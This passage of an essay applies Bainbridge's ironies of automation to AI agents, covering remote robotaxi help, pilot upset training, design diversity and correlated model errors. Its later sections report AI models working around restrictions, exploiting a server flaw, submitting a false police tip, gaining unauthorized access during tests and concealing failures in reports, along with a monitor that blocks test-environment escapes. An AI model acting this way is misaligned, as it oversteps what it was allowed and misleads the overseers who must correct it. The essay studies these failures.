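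These cases support the part of the worry about shared faults, though so far the harm has mostly been small. A stalled car appears in the crash data only if something hits it, so a fleet can have a very low rate of injuries per mile and still be vulnerable to many cars failing at once. Human drivers are very unlikely to fail this way because they don't share software.

### The people who help from a distance

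The power cut showed that driverless cars still have a human backup. When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, a remote assistant looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a route, while the software keeps control of the driving. Waymo says this help is for "challenging or uncommon situations" but does not publish how often its cars request it.

In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At that ratio, the average car can get help at most about 2.3% of the time. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars received help 2–4% of the time, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo's cars must therefore need less help than Cruise's did, at least on an ordinary day.

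Sharing assistants among many cars avoids one of Bainbridge's problems, because an assistant who serves 43 cars gets regular practice even if each car rarely needs help. But this backup works only while the cars need help at different times, a weakness it shares with the seven terminals at Swanwick. If a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, there would be about four cars for each assistant, and three of them would have to wait.

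Federal crash data don't show how many crashes remote assistants helped to prevent, or how many happened after an assistant gave a car wrong guidance. Waymo and Cruise both used remote assistance, but Waymo reports its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise reported a remote operator. The database also doesn't distinguish a person who gives a car guidance from one who drives it remotely.

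## Measures that keep rare failures from becoming severe

Waymo's remote assistants stay in practice because each serves dozens of cars. But most human backups watch a single system that rarely needs them. Employers and designers therefore have to keep these backups skilled and attentive in some other way, or have the machine handle the emergency itself.

### Practice for rare emergencies

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. She thought a very simple simulator could teach how a plant behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Some operators seem to want the practice. She knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was there.

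Aviation regulators mostly recommend manual flying without requiring it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines non-mandatory guidance on flying by hand, managing automation and monitoring, and the recommendations in EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) are also not mandatory. Flying by hand on an ordinary day mainly exercises the hand-eye skills that the 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had largely kept. It gives pilots little practice at working out what has failed.

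Congress made it compulsory for US airlines to train pilots for upsets, in which an aircraft leaves its normal range of attitudes or speeds. Since 12 March 2019, the FAA has had no power to exempt any major US airline. Under the rule in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), the training includes flying by hand without reliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. It is hard to tell from accident records whether the training works, because US airlines had almost no upset crashes in the decade before the rule took effect.

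Simulator experiments can at least test whether pilots can still use the skill when surprised. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, briefed 20 airline pilots on stall recovery and had them practise on eight upsets. Soon afterwards, each pilot faced the same stall twice, once after a warning and once while he thought he was taking part in a different test. The table shows how many followed each part of the recommended procedure.

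| Part of the procedure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded promptly to the stall warning and avoided another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

All the pilots recovered both times, and when surprised they lost on average less than 200 feet more height. Their first response then took 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0, partly because the researchers had just asked them to look away from the instruments. Landman and colleagues point out that they could not train the pilots to full proficiency, which might have made the skill more robust. Even so, pilots who had practised a procedure that same day often did not follow it when they didn't expect to need it.

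Making practice less predictable may help. In a later Dutch experiment, 20 airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The other ten faced the failures in mixed order, with varying winds and timing, and without a full explanation beforehand. All 20 then flew a circuit in which an engine and the rudder both failed. Nine pilots from the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two from the predictable group.

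The varied group was not significantly quicker to recognize a false airspeed reading, a fault that neither group had practised. This suggests that varied training helps people apply what they know to new combinations, but helps little with faults the training didn't cover. The tests also came soon after the practice, while the US rule allows up to two years between training sessions.

### Planted targets and temporary manual control

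Airport security services use software to keep baggage screeners alert. It adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they found it. The screener sees threats more often, and managers can measure the screener's performance.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. Planting images in only a few bags may help less. If one bag in 50 contained a planted threat, targets would still be almost as rare as in Wolfe's earlier experiment, where people missed 30% of them. Airport records can show how many planted images screeners find, but real bombs are too rare to show whether the planted images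 help screeners find those too.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would then stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, since people made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. Planted threat images largely avoid this loss of trust because the threat appears to be in the bag, so the screener has no reason to think the X-ray machine is faulty.

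Adaptive automation, which switches a task between machine and person, is another way to keep people involved. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested a version close to Bainbridge's period of manual control. Volunteers flew a simulator for three half-hour sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engines. Halfway through, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had missed too many of the routine's failures took over. The control groups never took over.

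All participants caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both adaptive groups caught significantly more. The benefit may come partly from the interruption itself, since short breaks also restored attention in the older vigilance experiments. The trial measured monitoring over an hour and a half, so it can't show whether ten minutes of manual control preserves a skill over months. Frequent switching also creates more handovers, and at each one the operator may be wrong about whether they or the automation is in control.

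### Making the automation easier to follow

Bainbridge suggested showing operators the target values next to the current readings, but saw that this wouldn't solve the monitoring problem. People won't watch such a display if the computer almost never fails, and a computer that can calculate the target values can also raise the alarm itself. She also passed on a suggestion to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant, so that operators can still read them if the computer fails.

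Signals that pilots can notice without looking at the right place seem to work better than labels on a display. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good Vibrations*, had pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed mode by itself. Pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist noticed more of these changes, and sooner, than pilots who had only the usual visual display. A pilot who feels the vibration knows that something has changed, but still has to understand what the new mode will do.

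Making a failure obvious can conflict with handing over control gradually if the machine stops suddenly. Designers can achieve both by having the automation keep working while it gives an early, unmistakable warning that it is approaching its limits. The autopilot of the 747SP that fell towards the Pacific could have given such a warning as its corrections grew.

In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control from an automated car. A five-second warning may therefore give a driver enough time to take the wheel but not enough to drive well. A gradual handover is possible only if the machine detects the problem early, and some failures, such as an aircraft's three speed probes icing up, develop too fast for that.

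### Taking the person out of the emergency

The opposite strategy is to have a person do the ordinary work and the machine handle the emergency. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works this way. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots crashed this way because they were distracted, disoriented, or unconscious from hard turns.

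The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command lists a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. If it kept interfering, pilots who fly low on purpose would have a reason to switch it off.

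Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it. But one was an unconscious student in a dive, who came round when the aircraft was already pulling up. The laboratory also projects that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths.

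Light aircraft now have a similar last resort. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it also starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency since the system was certified in 2020.

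Autoland's use on 20 December 2025 was successful, but it also revealed a weakness. A King Air with two pilots aboard lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet near the mountains of Colorado. Both pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. Autoland took over, and they let it land the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots let the system land the plane because of cloud, ice, mountains and the unexplained pressure loss, and because the system was "binary (all-or-nothing)", so they could not use part of it and do the rest themselves. The system also repeatedly and falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation". The landing shows that the system can work, but not how reliable it is, since a system that failed half the time would also have an even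 chance of succeeding on its first use.

Automatic intervention works best when one response is safe in almost every case and the machine can reliably detect when it is needed. For an F-16 about to hit the ground, climbing with wings level is nearly always the safest response. MCAS on the 737 MAX met neither condition. It relied on a single sensor, and pushing the nose down was deadly when that sensor was wrong.

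A safe state for the machine sometimes shifts the problem to other people, as when the program at Swanwick stopped and left its work to the staff, or when stalled robotaxis blocked streets. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all. For emergencies that require more actions than a person has time for, Bainbridge recommended automating some of them and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

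### Limiting shared faults

Better human backups help little when thousands of copies fail at once. In a staged roll-out, a company updates a few copies first and watches for trouble before updating more. This works well against faults that appear immediately, like the one in CrowdStrike's update.

A trial can miss rarer faults. If a fault affects each copy on one day in 1,000, a week's trial has only a 7% chance of revealing it with ten copies and a 50% chance with 100. The fault at Swanwick had stayed hidden for five years, so no reasonable trial would have found it. Running old and new versions side by side is also risky, as Knight Capital's mixture of old and new code showed.

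Giving the main and backup systems different designs is meant to protect against faults that testing misses. At Swanwick, a standby program written by another team might have handled the flight plan that stopped both computers, but only if that team had not also made a mistake that affected the same plan.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, each using radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

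Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

Suppose three of these programs vote, and the system fails if at least two are wrong.

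| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Three programs voting, on average | 37 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1 |

Using different designs made failures about 19 times rarer. This is a large benefit, but an engineer who assumed that the designs failed independently would have expected failures to be more than 600 times rarer. Critics objected that professional teams with a stricter process would share fewer mistakes. That may be true, but some inputs would still be harder than others for every team, and an error in the common specification would affect them all.

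### Users of AI agents

Many measures now proposed for people who oversee AI agents are versions of these older ones. Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test their proposals, recommend planting known errors in an agent's work, having people regularly do the task without AI, rotating jobs and enforcing breaks. They also recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before it asks for review, and not assigning the review to anyone who benefits from approving the work.

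Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers provides some outcome data on silent defects (those that passed the automatic check), although it was not designed to test remedies either.

| Possible measure | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Expose people to an obvious failure | They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after |
| Track how long people spend on a task | They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught a silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it |
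| Track eye movements | No reliable sign of whether they would catch a defect |
| Track heart rate and breathing | No reliable difference between caught and missed defects |

Feedback looks more promising, since participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. But every participant received feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice. The result for obvious failures suggests that planting errors may not help, although the tasks differed in difficulty and the failures were not deliberate tests of the reviewer. Planted errors are also closer than planted baggage images to what Bainbridge warned against, because they make the agent itself seem less reliable.

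Time spent is an imperfect measure, partly because fixing a defect takes time. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing more carefully.

The evidence is better for making people think before they see an AI's answer, though it doesn't come from users of agents. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of doing this, such as asking people to decide for themselves first. With these measures, people followed wrong advice less often than when the AI only explained its recommendations. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave such measures out.

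## Whether general-purpose AI will fail in the same way

Remedies from cockpits and control rooms will help users of AI agents only if AI fails the way older automation does. An autopilot does one job within limits its designers chose, while general-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, including some its developers never planned for. Some writers expect Bainbridge's ironies to apply to AI too, and others expect AI to stop needing a human backup. A third group thinks AI still fails too often for either prediction to matter yet.

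### The case that the old problems carry over

In his blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen goes through the first part of Bainbridge's paper almost line by line and concludes that most of it applies to AI agents. He expects developers to make errors rarer but never to eliminate them. The overseer then has to watch a system where very little happens, and nobody can do that well for long. He thinks the loss of skill is not yet visible, because people have only recently started using agents and still do much of the work themselves.

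Mitchell and colleagues describe further problems that pilots had only in a milder form. An AI agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can review them, and parts of the record of this work change or disappear as the agent runs. Users also mistake fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy. Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, but a confident, well-written wrong answer is hard to notice.

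They also warn of a feedback loop in which overseers who approve faulty work may help make later models worse, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. An inattentive pilot does not degrade the autopilot in this way.

Mode confusion carries over too, and may be harder to prevent. An aircraft displays its active mode, but an agent's behaviour depends on which instructions are still in its working memory, and the user may not see one drop out. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had told her agent to ask for confirmation before acting. It worked well in a test inbox for weeks, so she gave it her real one, where it lost the instruction and deleted the whole inbox. Yue noticed while it was happening and had to run to the computer to stop it.

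Weeks of success had also encouraged Yue to give the agent more access, which was a step towards drift, before her mode confusion occurred. Yue is an expert on AI safety and still made both mistakes, so informing users better is unlikely to be enough to prevent them.

Among the problems of earlier automation, shared faults carry over most directly to general-purpose AI. A defect in a popular model can affect everyone who uses it, including customers of different companies who may not know that their products are built on the same model.

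### The case that a general model is different

Older automation tends to stop in situations it wasn't designed to handle, as the autopilot of Air France 447 and the program at Swanwick did, and people then have to take over at the worst moment. A general-purpose model isn't limited to situations its designers planned for, and it can try another method when one fails, so ill-prepared operators may have to take over far less often.

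Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman about an agent that had his clothes collected for dry cleaning. It emailed the cleaner, arranged a time, confirmed the pickup through a doorbell camera and told him when it was done, though no one had programmed those steps in advance.

Unlike any autopilot, a general model can also help its operator by checking its own work, explaining what it did and teaching the operator how to do the task. The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did much the same for the programmers who asked it about concepts.

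The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whom Goldman quotes, describes waking up to find that his agent has done eight hours of work overnight. Friedrichsen says AI investors and vendors go further, claiming that AI will soon need no overseer. He rejects this claim because they profit from it, and because he thinks language models are very unlikely ever to work without errors. But a forecast can be right even if the forecaster profits from it, and a system does not have to be perfect to run unsupervised. Waymo's taxis crash, but they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

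Friedrichsen's point about timing is harder to answer. People may lose the skills they need to back up AI before it stops needing human backup. He suggests that companies may come to employ "AI fixers", who keep their skills by doing the work themselves and step in when an AI system fails.

A machine that carries on at the edge of its abilities also has a drawback. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its model Claude should not have taken:

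- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. An agent uses much the same ability to arrange a pickup without help as it does to get past a paywall. The crew have a chance to notice that an autopilot has reached its limit when it disconnects, but an agent that persists may give no such sign.

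Explanations are also less useful than they seem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what had caused its actions, and agents concealed failures in their reports. An explanation helps an overseer who can check it, but checking takes skill and attention that the overseer may be losing.

### Are AI failures rare yet?

Several people who build agents told Goldman that agents still need close supervision. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, said most agents in business "absolutely require a babysitter". Yoav Shoham, a former principal scientist at Google, thinks agents suit simple, low-stakes tasks. If they are right, agents still fail often enough to give their overseers plenty of practice, and the problems caused by rare failure have mostly not yet appeared.

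Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, pointed out that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes "chaotic" over 20 steps. If one wrong step ruins the task, the chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish 99% of such tasks, the agent would need 99.95% accuracy on each step. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes can perform much better. Opinions about agents also become outdated quickly. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Goldman that assigning coding work to an agent had seemed futuristic two years earlier and was now standard practice.

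*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, provides measurements. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general tasks such as web research and on 26 customer-service tasks such as issuing refunds. Each model attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts in which an agent completes a given task, its consistency is the average over all tasks of

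(2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always completes, or always fails, scores 1. A task that it completes four times out of five scores 0.36.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many failed on reworded instructions.

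Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall. But on the general tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse. This gives less reason to expect that an agent will ask for help when it needs it, because it must first recognize that it is likely to fail in that particular case.

The low consistency scores partly reflect how hard the tasks were. An agent that completed every task 99% of the time would score 0.96, so consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%. The results show that agents were not very reliable in mid-2026, but not that reliability must keep lagging.

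Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model judge how often the customer-service agents broke rules, such as checking a customer's identity or charging the right amount, and how serious each violation was. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The safety score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

where a mild violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. The scale also makes the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest, whereas real losses vary far more.

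The study tested each model five times on 26 tasks, for a total of 130 conversations per model. A severe violation that happened in 1% of conversations would appear about once, so the study can show that violations are becoming less common but not whether a larger share of them is severe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe.

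Companies' own monitoring covers far more cases. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs) and transferred data without authorization in fewer than 0.0002%. But a long task contains many completions. At a rate of 0.01%, the model would have about a 1% chance of getting around a restriction at least once in a task with 100 completions.

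Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour give very different figures. In one, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In another, where testers supplied the start of the model's output, Mythos Preview still behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some kinds of failure are already rare in ordinary use, but failures remain common on long, unfamiliar or adversarial tasks.

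### Random errors and systematic ones

If an AI model makes a mistake, another copy given the same task may or may not make it too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

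Suppose a shop needs 100 units of stock. One agent always orders 110, while another orders 90 or 110 with equal probability. The average squared error is 100 in both cases, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. If 1,000 such shops use the first agent, they order 10,000 units too many in total. If they use the second, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 300. So bias acts like a shared fault, and variance like independent failures. Some errors can't cancel, such as deleted inboxes, but they would still be spread out over time if they were random.

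Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, a larger share of the error was random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

In one family of models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller versions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random or more random, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

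Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. Averaging the answers from eight attempts cuts the variance to an eighth and leaves the bias unchanged. If variance made up 80% of the error, total error would fall by 70%. But this works only when someone can compare the attempts before any of them takes effect. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't reset it and try again.

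Hägele and colleagues measured bias only on tasks with a clear right answer, which many real tasks lack. They also warn that systematic errors could dominate if developers train models towards a badly specified goal. Persistence looks more like a systematic error. Anthropic had already reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview showed a "willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete tasks, and similar workarounds then turned up on several unrelated websites. The tendency to look for a workaround seems fairly consistent, even though each workaround may be unpredictable.

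### Errors that different models share

Using models from several companies should protect against a defect in any one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models differ by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
|---|---|---|
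| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, a growing proportion of their remaining errors may therefore be shared. A larger proportion of failures would then affect many users, though the number of such failures might not increase.

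Random choice is a rather low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people also tend to choose the same ones. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on some of the same inputs partly for a similar reason.

The reason makes little difference to a company that wants one model to check another. Comparing two models' answers to the first set of questions would reveal a problem in only 40% of the cases where both were wrong, instead of the 67% expected if they chose their wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

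They also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. If every employer had picked interviewees at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Part of the difference is legitimate, since some applicants were a poor fit for the job and good models should agree about that. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has little to gain from applying elsewhere.

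### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer who tests a model 900 times and sees no failure can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 300. Deployed models answer billions of requests a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap by extracting more information from each test. Instead of recording only whether a request led to a harmful answer, they estimated the probability p that it would, even when p was tiny. They converted each probability to a score,

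−log(−log p)

and found that the highest score in a sample rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. By fitting a line to the ten highest scores in a small test, they could predict the most dangerous request in a much larger one.

Tiny probabilities matter because they add up. The chance of at least one harmful answer among n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

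so a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones and colleagues mainly forecast whether models would reveal how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is much better than no forecast, but the margin is wide. If it applied to accidents, a forecast of one severe failure a year would be compatible with ten a year or one a decade.

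The method also assumes that people will use the model as the testers did. Yue's agent worked for weeks in a test inbox but failed in the real one, and extrapolating from the test inbox might not have predicted that failure. The method does not estimate how much harm a failure does, so it can help estimate how often failures occur but not how severe they are.

### How long failures go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did little damage. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune quotes the police department as saying that such cases involve "real victims,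 grieving families". Anthropic said that the cases of this kind it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

More serious failures have taken even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, not realising that the test environment was connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

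Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records of tests that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. It then screened about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. People could not read nearly that many records. But if models tend to share errors, a model may overlook some of similar models' failures.

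Long delays, like inattention, make failures worse by letting them continue or recur. A driver who looks away for five seconds can cause a death, but a false tip can go unaddressed for 81 days without much harm. The danger grows as people give agents work in which mistakes accumulate or can't be undone, such as moving money or changing other systems' code.

Anthropic responded partly by automating its emergency response. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. In October the company also cut off live web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

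### Why lists of incidents can't settle the question

The number of incidents on a public list depends on three things:

incidents listed = uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone finds and publishes

If a list of published failures doubles in a year while use grows tenfold and the share of failures published stays the same, failures per use have fallen by 80%. The list could also double with no change in use or the failure rate if companies became twice as good at finding failures.

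Even when the number of uses is known, the rate depends on which uses are counted. Anthropic's three original cases among 141,000 security tests give a rate of one in 47,000. The four cases among all 481 million records give one in 120 million, which is about 2,500 times lower. We can infer little about customers from either rate, because the models in these tests ran without the safeguards of the released versions.

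The rate can also be very high in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could be roughly 10% to 35%.

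Incident lists are an even worse guide to severity. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) collected 222 incidents involving AI agents at work from three public databases. They point out that such databases contain only harms that someone observed, reported and made public. A deleted company database is more likely to make the news than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, so severe failures will seem to make up a larger share of all failures than they do. The databases also miss the gradual loss of skill, because it produces no incident to record.

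La Malfa and colleagues had a language model generate 8,356 possible failures for 2,078 job tasks, to cover risks that have not yet caused visible harm. Mistaken actions by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and the erosion of workers' abilities 21.3%. Workers rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios at 4.03 out of 5 on average. But the percentages show how often the model generated each kind of failure, not how often those failures happen.

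A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September 2026, but this can't be compared with Anthropic's count unless both companies say how much usage they searched and how. It would be better to take a random sample of agents' work for each new model and have the same reviewers judge the severity of every failure. The companies have the records, and Anthropic's search shows that screening them on a large scale is possible.

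### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations for the next few years.

| | The old problems carry over | General models are different | Failures are not yet rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents' errors that users catch | Falls as agents improve | Matters less, because AI catches most errors first | Changes little, because users still see many errors |
| Severe failures per task | Fall more slowly than small ones, or rise | Fall about as fast as small ones | Stay common on long, unfamiliar tasks |
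| Average harm per failure | Rises | Stays level or falls | Depends mainly on what people let agents do |
| Failures that affect many users at once | Become a larger share | Stay rare if AI checkers catch shared errors | Are hard to pick out among many individual failures |

Both views may also prove right, but at different times. AI systems still fail often on difficult work. As failures become rarer, people may stop checking and lose practice while they are still needed, and this is when the first view predicts the most trouble. The second view could come true later, if AI systems learn when to stop and can catch errors that other models share. Neither ability was dependable in the 2025 and 2026 studies.

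The earliest evidence will probably come from programming, where agents already do much of the work and companies can test code long after someone has approved it. If the first view is right, reviewers will let through a growing share of agents' mistakes even as agents make fewer of them. The number of incidents in the news is a poor test, because it could rise under any of the three views if people keep giving agents more to do.
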